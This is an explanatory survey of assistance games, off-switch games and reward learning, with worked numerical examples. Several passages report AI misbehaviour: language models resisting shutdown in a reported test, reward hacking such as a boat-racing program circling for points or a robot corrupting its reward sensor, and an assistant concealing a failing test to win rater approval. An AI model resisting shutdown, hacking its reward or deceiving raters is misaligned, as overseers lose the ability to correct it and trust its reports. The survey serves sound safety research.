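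The proposed remedy starts with a simpler robot that uses no prior and acts on the single most likely θ, with a limit on the size of the weights. If any robot that infers θ and acts on its estimate would follow the human's first order, this one will too. Its actions also stay the same if it assumes the wrong β. These properties allow a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally and checks whether what it inferred from each order alone would have led it to the same action. If it nearly always would have, the robot begins to use its own judgement. Otherwise its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In simulation, the test helped when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

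### When the reward itself contains an error

According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Milli and colleagues disagreed with Ryan Carey about whether deference that depends on uncertainty was a strength or a flaw. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) drops the assumption that the designers have programmed the robot correctly.

In Carey's example, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action earns 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50, and a safe one earns 1. In 10% of cases a programmer has reversed a sign, so the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky action at 2 or 54 and always chooses it, whatever the human reveals about θ. Half of these cases end in a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. All other cases earn at most 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does. Adding an off switch worth 0 doesn't help, because the faulty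 robot still values the risky action more and ignores the switch.

Carey then considers a robot that shuts down whenever the human tells it to, without weighing the order. The human asks for the safe action and, if the robot ignores this, orders a shutdown. This earns 1 in the 90% of cases where the reward is correct and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route that gives the human no chance to press the switch, it takes that route, which again leads to a loss of 50.

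Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown has problems of its own. If the reward is large, even a correctly programmed robot tries to get itself switched off. If the reward equals what the robot would have received by continuing, the robot is indifferent, but then any small benefit from avoiding the switch, such as another use for the switch's parts, is enough to make the robot avoid it.

Carey also found a gap in the test that Milli and colleagues proposed. Suppose a robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. If the human keeps ordering the good one, the robot predicts every order, passes the test, and then performs the bad action indefinitely.

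These examples show that uncertainty about θ does not protect against a mistake in the formula that contains θ. Their probabilities and losses are invented, so they don't show how often such errors would occur. Carey notes that a wrong prior can do the same damage. People need an off switch most when other safeguards have failed, so it should not depend on the reward being right. Carey recommends a small, separately verified module that can override everything else, in a system that has no incentive to remove it.

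Later proposals also separate safety from the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can guarantee all the properties Soares and others wanted in a correctable machine if the machine can also tamper with its reward. It instead ranks several safety rewards above the task reward, so the machine considers the task only when choosing among actions that are equally good on safety. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the assistance game and attaches a shutdown instruction to every action. It argues for combining uncertainty with utilities in which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. Designers still have to write the safety rewards correctly, although these may be simpler than a full account of what people want.

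Telling language models to accept shutdown has had mixed results. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a test in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown and kept answering in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing them to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind explained to three leading models how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared. Thorstad concludes that such results are weak evidence about catastrophic cases, and that many technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. Nobody trained these models to play an assistance game, so the results don't test the off-switch theorem.

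### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows, while keeping both players rational. In their example, a person wants to delete some files and the robot has a program that might do it. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the robot knows whether the program is a legacy or a modern one. The four combinations are equally likely. Running the program earns:

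| | Legacy program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the program would give an average reward of −1. A person with version 2.0 should agree. The average reward is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the robot runs legacy programs without asking and asks only about modern ones, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. No other pair of policies does better, so a robot that serves a perfectly rational person should sometimes act without asking. The policy works partly because a person who is asked now knows that the program is modern.

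Garber and colleagues proved that if the human sees everything the robot sees, the robot can always defer without losing any reward. If the robot sees everything the human sees, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the robot ask less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the human can see only the first digit, the best robot always asks. If the human can see the whole number, the best robot runs one kind of program without asking, and the average reward rises from 1 to 4/3. The human can now veto exactly the worst combination, version 1.0 with the other kind of program, provided the robot asks only about that kind.

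Letting the robot send short messages can have the same effect. One additional message can be enough to change the robot from always asking to almost never asking. But if the robot can report everything it has seen, it can again always defer without losing anything.

The robot in these examples bypasses the human to get them a better result, so it does nothing wrong by the game's measure. The danger is that a robot with a faulty reward would also act alone in these situations, where the human would have trouble noticing. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a CIRL robot will shut down whenever an attentive human would ask it to. Two of these are that the robot knows what the human has observed and that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

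### Deferring and learning are different

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions whether the robot maximises expected utility, whether it is certain to update by Bayes' rule, and whether it can learn exactly what the human prefers. Neth starts from I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had compared to their own result. The theorem can fail for a decision-maker that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, because evidence is sometimes misleading. It can also fail for one that thinks it might update incorrectly. A real machine should allow for that possibility, since exact Bayesian updating takes too much computation for large problems.

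These two objections don't affect the simplest form of the game. If the human is always right and their decision takes effect automatically, waiting is at least as good as either alternative for every value of U, so even a robot that gives extra weight to bad outcomes would wait. The objections matter when the human's answer could be misleading, or when the robot hears the answer and then makes its own choice.

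For the third assumption, Neth imagines a robot that may book a hotel for Alice. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so the robot is 90% sure that she wants it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects her preference. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, the robot does better to book without asking. Answers may mislead the robot because the line is noisy, or because people lie, deceive themselves or answer strategically.

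The robot with payoffs of +1 and −2 was also 90% confident, yet it would still defer to a human who erred up to 18% of the time. It tolerated more error because its bad action did twice as much harm as its good action did good, whereas an unwanted hotel harms Alice by 5 on average and a wanted one benefits her by 45. A robot of this kind is most willing to ask about actions it believes could do serious harm, so its deference depends on how well it judges harm.

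At an error rate of 2%, asking Alice and obeying her is worth about 39.7. If the robot hears her answer and then decides for itself, the value is 40, because it would book the hotel whatever she said. The robot therefore has a reason not to obey her, though it loses nothing by listening.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that a robot may not defer to a human who makes mistakes. Neth adds that this undermines the reason for making the robot uncertain about the reward, which was to spare designers from specifying it correctly. Whether the robot defers depends on its prior, and the right prior may be just as hard to specify. Neth applies this to Russell's example of a machine whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If its prior makes it confident enough that people would accept this, the machine will go ahead without asking.

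## What differs when the robot learns from scores alone

A robot that learns from pushes, or decides whether to disable its off switch, relies on a model of how people behave. Reinforcement learning seems to need no such model. For example, the person might never touch the coffee arm and only enter a score once the cup is on the table.

The arm can take the same four routes as when the person accidentally lifted the cup. The person's true weights are −1 for length, −1 for time over the laptop and 0 for height. Each route's score equals its true reward.

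| Route | Length | Laptop | Height | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, low | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.90 |
| Straight, high | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.95 |
| Detour, low | 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.70 |
| Detour, high | 0.75 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.75 |

The arm takes the low, straight route and receives a score of −0.90. If it treats the routes as unrelated, it has to carry four cups, one along each route, to find the best one, and two of those cups pass over the laptop. After one push, the one-at-a-time arm switched to the low detour while it was still carrying the first cup.

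Learning theorists call this *bandit feedback*, after the gambler who sees only the payout of the machine they played. In the repeated game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, the assistant sees only the reward for the actions that the two players took. Unlike the human, it doesn't know θ, so it cannot work out what any other actions would have earned.

The arm can learn more from each score if it knows which features make up the reward. If it knows that the reward is a weighted sum and that length has a weight of −1, the first score gives it the equation 0.4 × (laptop weight) + 0.3 × (height weight) = −0.40. Many pairs of weights satisfy this, including the correct pair, −1 and 0, and the pair 0 and −1.33, under which the straight route is still the best. If the low detour then scores −0.70, the height weight must be 0, because that route never crosses the laptop, and the equation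 gives a laptop weight of −1. Two exact scores are therefore enough to determine the sizes of both weights, whereas the sizes learned from a push depend on the learning rate that the designer chose.

The push still has the advantage of indicating which way to change the route. An arm that expected a score of −0.50 and received −0.90 can infer that something is wrong with the route, but not what to try instead. The calculation also needs a person who can score routes to two decimal places on a consistent scale. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* describes a more general trade-off, in which numerical rewards carry little information, while demonstrations take a lot of effort and may carry more information than the task needs.

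### The number as the goal

A larger difference is how the robot uses the scores. A reinforcement learner tries to maximize their total, so a high score counts as success even if the person entered it by mistake or the arm found a way to press the button itself. In a CIRL game, the robot tries to maximize a reward that it may never see. It treats a push, a word or a rating only as evidence about θ, and pressing the button itself gives it no such evidence.

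*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) collects examples of what can go wrong when a robot or program aims only to maximise its reward. In a boat-racing game, a program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and earned a high score while losing every race. In an imagined case, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) use the term *reward hacking* for behaviour that satisfies a badly specified reward against the designer's interests, and call it a chief concern in AI alignment.

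Everitt and colleagues put all such cases into one model. Each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the robot observes:

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

The function C_s changes every true reward to 1 in the shower and leaves it unchanged in an ordinary room. The robot observes the resulting reward, R̂, but its designers want it to maximise the true reward, Ṙ.

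If any pattern of corruption is possible, no robot is guaranteed to do well. Every world has a mirror world that replaces each true reward r with 1 − r and alters the corruption so that the readings stay the same. The robot cannot distinguish the two worlds, so it behaves identically in both, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step. Everitt and colleagues deduce that the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. For example, the robot could give up the shower and bake cakes, but it cannot rule out that the cake readings are the false ones.

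In an easier version of the problem, only a few states can be corrupt, the robot can reach any state and stay there, and good states are plentiful. Even then, a robot that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one does no better in the worst case than a robot that maximises the observed reward. Both lose 1 − 1/n per step on average, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, the loss is 0.9 out of a possible 1.

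The second robot fails because it has nothing to check its evidence against. After visiting every state, it settles on the one whose reading seems most promising under its prior. In some possible world, that state is corrupt and is the worst one. A robot that treats its readings as evidence therefore still needs evidence from another source.

### Checking a state from outside it

An ordinary reinforcement learner learns a state's reward only by being in that state. Everitt and colleagues call such states *self-observing*. If the reward reading in the shower is inflated, readings from other states can't reveal the error.

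The alternative is *decoupled* feedback, in which the robot can learn about one state while it is in another. The smallest example has two states, rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one corrupt state, where everything the robot observes can be false.

| Learner | Observed in state 1 | Observed in state 2 | True rewards that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the present state's reward | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
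| Sees both rewards from either state | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | (0, 1) |

The first learner can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both readings to be false. The second has two reports that agree, and at most one can come from a corrupt state, so both must be right.

By the general theorem, a robot can learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that state from a place known to be safe, or from more than 2q places, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt states. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer. For example, if q = 1 and the robot learns in both the kitchen and the hall that showering is worth 0, but reads 1 in the shower, it should conclude that the true value is 0. A robot that pursues the reading would have no use for this information, but under these conditions the regret per step of a robot that pursues the true reward falls to zero in the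 long run.

Everitt and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning meets the condition only when there is no corruption. A robot that learns values from stories could collect enough independent reports, because it can learn about almost any situation almost wherever it is. A robot that learns from a supervisor can ask for a careful evaluation back in the laboratory, where its sensors are known to work.

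What a person does in one state reveals how they compare the states they could reach from it, so a CIRL robot learns about states it is not in, but usually only nearby ones. Everitt and colleagues report that researchers had argued at conferences about whether this made CIRL safe. Some thought it did because the robot has no incentive to corrupt its own evidence, while others thought the robot was as vulnerable as any reinforcement learner.

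The counterexample has two rooms. The robot can move itself and the person to either room, or it can let the person's action affect where they go. In the second room, a fault makes the robot always see the person choose the action that favours staying. The person is actually trying to get to the first room, and succeeds half the time. What the robot sees would fit equally well if the person wanted to stay and managed it only half the time. If the robot thinks faults are rare, it concludes that the person likes the second room and keeps them there permanently. The person has no influence over where they go from the first room, so the robot can see nothing there that would correct its mistake.

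This required a more elaborate construction than the shower did, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that CIRL robots may be less vulnerable for that reason. The coffee arm has some of the same protection, because a push above the laptop gives it information about a detour it has never taken. It also has some of the same weakness. If its force sensor misread pushes only above the laptop, the arm would need pushes elsewhere on the table to discover the fault, and people have little reason to push it there.

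For robots that have only scores, Everitt and colleagues propose *quantilisation*. The robot picks at random among all the states with readings above a threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest reading. Suppose one state in a thousand is corrupt, good states are common, and the robot can stay in any state. A suitable threshold then keeps the average regret per step below about 0.06. The shower is one of many states with high readings, so the robot will probably end up somewhere else. Their version for more realistic environments is a theoretical construction that they call unsuitable for practical use.

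### What people mean by a score

In these results, the false readings come from faulty sensors and badly chosen measures. When a person supplies the score, a robot can also misunderstand what the person means by it.

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 players teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie learned by standard reinforcement learning. The players could teach her only by sending rewards between −1 and 1, which they could do at any moment, and they could attach a reward to an object by clicking on it. The instructions described the rewards as feedback, and the algorithm treated each one as a judgement on what had just happened.

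Many players used rewards attached to objects to suggest what Sophie should do next. Fifteen of the 18 players rewarded the empty bowl or the empty baking tray while it was still on the shelf, which makes sense only as a suggestion to pick it up. Eight players gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had last used. If a learner treats such a reward as praise for its last action, it learns something the teacher didn't intend.

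On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive, and most players gave mostly positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was getting most things wrong. Some players said they thought she would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that players stopped giving negative rewards because Sophie did not visibly react to them. Players rewarded her more often once they had seen that it worked, and many stopped attaching rewards to objects when they noticed that this made no difference. All but one taught her the task, so people can adapt to an algorithm built on wrong assumptions about their feedback, at least in a small game.

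A bias towards praise can be harmful if the robot adds up its rewards. If someone gives the arm +1 for each step towards the table and nothing for a step back, the arm can collect more reward by rocking back and forth than by delivering the cup. If the person also gave −1 for each step back, the rocking would total zero, as it does under potential shaping without discounting. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) cite earlier studies in which robots that maximised human feedback as a reward often fell into such loops.

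For that reason, many researchers began to treat a person's score as a comment on the robot's behaviour. Their methods still assumed that the same action would get the same score regardless of what the robot had done before. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for paid tasks, who trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After every step, the trainer scored the dog on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats). In the first two runs, some dogs walked straight through the green squares, some took a safe but roundabout path, and others took the best path. In the third run, every dog took the roundabout path, and the researchers compared the scores that trainers gave its first step.

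| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average score for the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

Trainers who had seen worse behaviour praised the same step that the other trainers penalised. The first group's scores differed significantly from those of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that people score an action by its *advantage*, the amount by which it beats the robot's current behaviour:

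$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

The advantage of an action a is Q^π − V^π, where Q^π is the total reward for taking a and then following the current policy π, and V^π is the total for following π from the start. If the arm always takes the low, straight route, worth −0.90, the high detour has an advantage of +0.15. Once the arm always takes the low detour, worth −0.70, the high detour has an advantage of −0.05. The low detour now has an advantage of zero, so a person who scores actions by their advantage stops praising the arm once it has learned the task.

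The dog experiment supports the idea that scores are relative, but it does not fit the formula exactly. A dog that repeats its usual path has an advantage of zero, yet trainers gave it clearly negative scores, perhaps because they expected it to improve.

A robot can lose what it has learned if it misinterprets such scores. TAMER, an earlier method, treats each score as a sample of how good an action is and always takes the action with the highest estimate. MacGlashan and colleagues used many quick rewards to train a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The trainer meant the reward as approval, but a reward smaller than the current estimate for an action lowers that estimate. If the estimates had been 10 for staying and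 6 for driving, a new sample of 1 could have lowered the estimate for staying to 5.5.

Their own method, COACH, uses the score f to change the policy directly:

$$\Delta w = \alpha f\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid s)$$

Here w stands for the numbers that define the policy and α for the learning rate. Any positive score makes the action more likely and any negative score makes it less likely, so a small reward for staying still cannot make the robot less likely to stay still. If the scores equal the advantage, the method converges to a policy that no small change would improve. Each score already includes the action's later effects, so the robot does not need to add up later scores. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version that also gives credit to earlier actions converges when the scores equal the advantage.

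Using COACH, the wheeled robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. Using TAMER, it learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that combined simpler skills. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how COACH interprets scores, so the trial does not show how well other people would train the robot. The proof also assumes that scores equal the advantage, which a trainer can only estimate by watching the robot.

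### Learning first or learning while acting

COACH and TAMER both start from a theory of what people mean by their scores, so they go some way towards treating scores as evidence. A robot might go further and infer a full reward function from scores, comparisons or demonstrations, then maximise it. This approach, called *reward learning*, still differs from playing an assistance game.

Rohin Shah, the first author of *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), explained on the podcast TalkRL that a reward-learning system has one module that estimates what the person wants and another that acts on the estimate. In an assistance game, he said, a single module does both, so its plans can depend on what it expects to learn later.

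Shah's example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make it, wait for Alice to come home, ask her which filling to use, and finish the pie. Suppose the crust takes an hour, the filling and baking take another, and Alice gets home in an hour. This robot serves the right pie after two hours. A robot that must finish learning before it acts can wait for her and serve the right pie after three hours, or guess the filling now and be right one time in three.

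The robot in an assistance game can also ask only questions whose answers could affect its plans. A reward learner that tries to improve its estimate in general might ask how much Alice minds cups passing over laptops, even if there is no laptop in the kitchen.

According to Shah, the two approaches are equivalent when all the communication comes before all the action. The simulated experiments by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nearly fit this description, since the robot acts alone after a demonstration. The coffee arm built by Losey and colleagues falls in between, because it learns during the task but plans as if it were about to receive the answer without any effort on its part. A baking robot designed that way would start with the crust, which suits every pie, but would never plan to ask about the filling.

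### Comparisons and the training of language models

Many people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score either one. Suppose the person prefers the low detour to the low, straight route. The detour is 0.2 longer and spends 0.4 less time over the laptop, so if the weight on length is −1, the laptop weight must be −0.5 or lower. The arm can apply this to routes it has never tried. It doesn't learn how far below −0.5 the weight lies, or anything about height, which is the same on both routes. In general, if the person makes no mistakes and the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison rules out all the weights on one side of a plane through the space of possible weights.

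Like a push on the robot, a comparison indicates which direction is better, but only between the options someone chose to show. It usually comes after the robot has acted, as a score does.

Companies train language models partly on such comparisons, using *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters compare or grade a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning then trains the first model to produce responses with high predicted ratings. Like inverse reinforcement learning, RLHF starts by treating people's choices as evidence. But it then rewards the model for any response with a high predicted rating, even if the rating is high because of a mistake that raters reliably make.

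Laidlaw and colleagues argued in 2025 that learning from scores alone gives an assistant a reason to deceive, because people sometimes approve of responses that do not help them. Suppose a coding assistant can either admit that it failed to fix a bug, which is worth 0.5 to the user, or hide the failing test, which is worth 0. Raters give the admission 0.5, and they give the concealment 0 if they notice it and 1 if they don't. If they notice 30% of the time, concealment scores 0.7 on average, so training favours it. Training would favour the admission only if raters noticed more than half the time. In an assistance game, the same assistant would get 0.5 for the admission and 0 for the concealment, whether or not anyone noticed it.

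Laidlaw and colleagues also point out that training an assistant to give highly rated single responses discourages it from asking questions. Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the assistant answers immediately, assuming the likelier meaning, it scores 1 when right and 0 when wrong, for an average of 0.6. A clarifying question might score only 0.3 from a rater who sees nothing else, even if it leads to an answer worth 0.9. In a related criticism, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argued in 2026 that approval of individual outputs tends not to reflect what happens afterwards. They think this matters even more for robots, because a robot's movements and a person's reactions keep affecting each other.

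Both papers cite other work for these criticisms and use them as reasons to study assistance games. Neither measures how often trained models mislead their raters. The problem with questions comes partly from rating single responses, and people could rate whole conversations instead. Shah distinguishes how designers train a system from what the system does once trained, and says that training with human feedback can produce a system that behaves as if it were in an assistance game.

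An assistance game removes the incentive to deceive only if its designers set it up correctly. The assistant's objective is to maximize the user's true reward, but it has to infer that reward from what the user does. If the assistant hides a failed test, the user may reply that they are satisfied. An assistant whose model of the user leaves out the possibility of being fooled will take that reply as evidence that the user did not care about the test.

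### Where scores work better

Assistance games need a model that predicts how a person will respond to the assistant's actions, and RLHF does not. Laidlaw and colleagues count this as one of the two main obstacles to using assistance games on complex tasks, since an assistant with a poor model of people may work badly with real ones. Everitt and colleagues also say that reinforcement learners are often much easier to build than CIRL robots. When the score measures the result itself, the robot isn't learning from human behaviour, so it does not need to separate people's goals from their mistakes.

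A score also lets a robot find solutions that its teacher could not. Someone who does not know the fastest way across a crowded table can still time each attempt. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go from the results of games against itself and beat the strongest earlier programs. A robot that infers a reward can also outdo its teacher, because it plans with its own abilities, but this depends on having inferred the right reward, whereas a robot that learns from scores can test a surprising solution by trying it and seeing how it scores.

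Some tasks can be scored reliably and automatically. Software can run a program against a set of tests or check each step of a formal proof as many times as training requires, without a person present. For such tasks there may be little reason to infer anything from behaviour. But automatic scores can also be unreliable, as in the boat race, where the game's scores were a poor measure of racing. In the coffee task, automatic scores would be incomplete. A clock can time the delivery and a scale can weigh the spilled coffee, but information about how much someone minds a cup above their laptop has to come from that person.

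### A score as a choice

Once a person has to supply the score, it becomes one more piece of behaviour for the robot to interpret. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan describe one way to interpret nearly every kind of feedback. The robot asks what else the person could have done, and what robot behaviour each option stands for. It then assumes that the person chose among the options by the Boltzmann rule:

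$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

Here c is the option the person chose, ψ(c) is the robot behaviour that option stands for, and r is the reward for that behaviour. The sum runs over all the options.

| What the person does | The options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two routes | The two routes | The route itself |
| Pushes the arm | Every push they could have given | The planned route, bent by that push |
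| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping there, or finishing the planned route |
| Gives a score of +1 or −1 | The two scores | The robot's route for +1, the route the person expected for −1 |
| Writes a reward function | Every reward function they could have written | The behaviour that function leads to |

The scheme does not fit everything perfectly. For the off switch and for scores, Jeon and colleagues had to change the original methods slightly.

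According to the row for scores, the same route can earn opposite scores depending on what the person expected. Suppose the arm takes the high detour, worth −0.75, and β is 10. A person who expected the low, straight route, worth −0.90, has an 82% probability of giving +1. One who expected the low detour, worth −0.70, has only a 38% probability of doing so. The model could also explain why trainers penalised the virtual dog for repeating its usual path, if they had expected something better.

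It also shows how a robot can misread a score. Suppose the person expected the low detour and scores the high one −1, but the arm assumes they expected the low, straight route. The arm takes the score to mean that the straight route would have been better. If it already knows that the person is indifferent to height, it concludes that the laptop weight is probably weaker than −0.625, when the true weight is −1. Enough scores like this would send the arm back over the laptop. Jeon and colleagues point out more generally that when the options are implicit, the robot may be wrong about what they were.

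The last row applies even to the reward that a designer writes into a robot before anyone uses it. A designer who tested the coffee arm at an empty table might reward it only for short paths. That reward produces the same route across an empty table whether or not the designer minds cups above laptops, so a designer with either preference could have written it. An arm that maximises the written reward will carry a cup over a laptop if the shortest path crosses one. An arm that treats the written reward as a choice the designer made learns nothing from it about laptops, so it remains uncertain and has a reason to find out whether the designer minds.

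## Computing the robot's policy beyond small examples

A robot arm that is unsure whether its owner minds cups above laptops has a reason to find out, but it must still work out when to watch, ask or carry on. The coordinator described earlier turns this problem into an ordinary POMDP, which can be solved exactly only for tiny games because the number of possible plans grows in two ways.

The robot's policy has to cover every belief the robot might come to hold, and even with two possible goals the belief can be any number between 0 and 1. Exact algorithms build *conditional plans*, which each specify an action for now and a follow-up plan for each action the human might take next. In a kitchen game with only two ingredients, each player can prepare either one or do nothing. If the human's behaviour is fixed, the robot has 3 one-step plans, 3 × 3³ = 81 two-step plans and about 1.6 million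 three-step plans.

A joint plan must also specify a human action for every possible θ. With two recipes there are 9 ways to do this, so the coordinator has 27 actions instead of 3. The number of three-step plans rises to about 4 × 10¹⁸. Algorithms discard plans that are not the best for any belief, but only after building them.

### Working backwards from the robot's replies

Malik and colleagues removed the need to list the human's rules. Their method relies on the human knowing θ and seeing everything the robot sees. POMDP algorithms work backwards from the last step, so when they evaluate a plan, they have already computed the value of each follow-up under every θ. They can use these values to calculate what the human would do.

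Suppose the coffee arm plans to wait and then copy the person's route. Without discounting, someone who wants to avoid the laptop gets 4 from the detour and 0 from the direct route, while someone who wants the shortest path gets 0 from the detour and 2 from the direct route. The algorithm picks the better route for each person without evaluating the three other rules. With ten possible rewards, it compares two routes ten times instead of evaluating 1,024 rules.

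In symbols, let σ be a plan in which the robot takes action a_R now and follows the plan v(a_H) if the human does a_H. Let s include both the state of the world and θ. Then

$$V_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a_H} Q_H(a_H), \qquad Q_H(a_H) = \mathbb{E}\big[V_{v(a_H)}(s')\big]$$

where V_σ(s) is the value of the plan in s, Q_H(a_H) is what the human can expect after choosing a_H, and the average covers the states s′ that the two actions may lead to. The maximum replaces the search over rules. Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is still optimal, and that each step of planning takes less time and memory by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|. They timed both versions in the kitchen with two ingredients:

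| Possible recipes | Standard method | Modified method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified method is about 3,500 times faster. It is still sensitive to the number of actions. Adding a third ingredient raised its running time to five seconds, while the standard method had not finished after two hours. For larger kitchens, one of which had about ten billion states, Malik and colleagues made the same change to approximate algorithms. With four recipes and four ingredients, a method that samples possible futures earned an average of 0.63 with the change and 0.43 without it, where a correct meal earns 1.

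The method also works for a human who does not always choose the best action, provided that the human's choices depend on the values Q_H, as a Boltzmann-rational human's do. An average over the human's likely actions then replaces the maximum. But Q_H depends on the robot's plan, so the model still assumes that the human knows how the robot will respond.

That assumption matters in their simulations. With three ingredients and four recipes, the pair cooked the right meal more than 90% of the time when the human took the robot's learning into account, even if she made Boltzmann errors. When she acted as if alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and 40% if she was not. Malik and colleagues also found signs of teaching in a small pilot with real people, which they describe as very preliminary.

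### Building a house without the blueprint

Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in Minecraft with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20. The players share a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Here θ is a house blueprint that only the human sees, drawn from a collection of houses that people designed. A player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, which gives over 20,000 actions, although few are possible at any given moment. The reward for an action is the reduction in the number of placements and breakages still needed to finish the house, so placing a correct block earns +1 and placing one that must later be removed earns −1.

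Even the modified method fails here, since it calculates the human's best action separately for each θ. Instead of looking for the best pair of policies, Laidlaw and colleagues therefore fixed a model of the human and looked for the assistant's best response to it. This leaves a POMDP with one decision-maker, but the simulated human never adapts its signalling to suit this particular assistant.

They first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard *model-free* algorithm, which adjusts a policy according to the rewards it earns without predicting what will happen next. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint, but otherwise it learned to do almost nothing. An untrained assistant puts most of its blocks in the wrong place, so it soon learns to stop placing them. The reward is also noisy because it includes points for the human's blocks.

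Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it places itself helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous. Such an assistant may gain by stopping the human from placing blocks so that it can place them instead.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, which chooses its moves by simulating how the game might continue. That requires knowing what each move leads to and what it earns. In an assistance game, the next state depends on the human's action and the reward depends on θ, so the assistant's neural network has to predict both. It takes in the history of play and has four outputs:

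| Output | Use in the search |
|---|---|
| Promising assistant actions | Decides which actions to try first |
| Expected future reward | Values the position where a simulation stops |
| Probability of each block type at each position in the finished house | Estimates the reward for an action |
| Probability of each human action | Simulates the human's next move |

Each simulation starts from the history so far, h, and picks the assistant action that maximises

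$$Q(h,a_R) + c\,\pi(a_R \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a_R)}$$

Q is the average result of trying the action so far, N counts the tries, π is the network's first output, and c sets how strongly the search favours actions it has tried less. The algorithm then draws a human action from the fourth output, adds both actions to the history and estimates the reward. If the network gives a probability of 0.7 that a position should hold stone and 0.3 that it should be empty, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, placing stone is worth −0.2, so the assistant does better to leave the position alone for now. The simulation continues until it reaches a history it has not reached before, and the network then estimates the remaining reward. During training the assistant runs 100 simulations and favours the actions it tried most often.

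Each simulated human action leads to a new history, with a new prediction of the house. The search can therefore estimate the value of waiting for the human to reveal more, which the coffee arm built by Losey and colleagues could not do.

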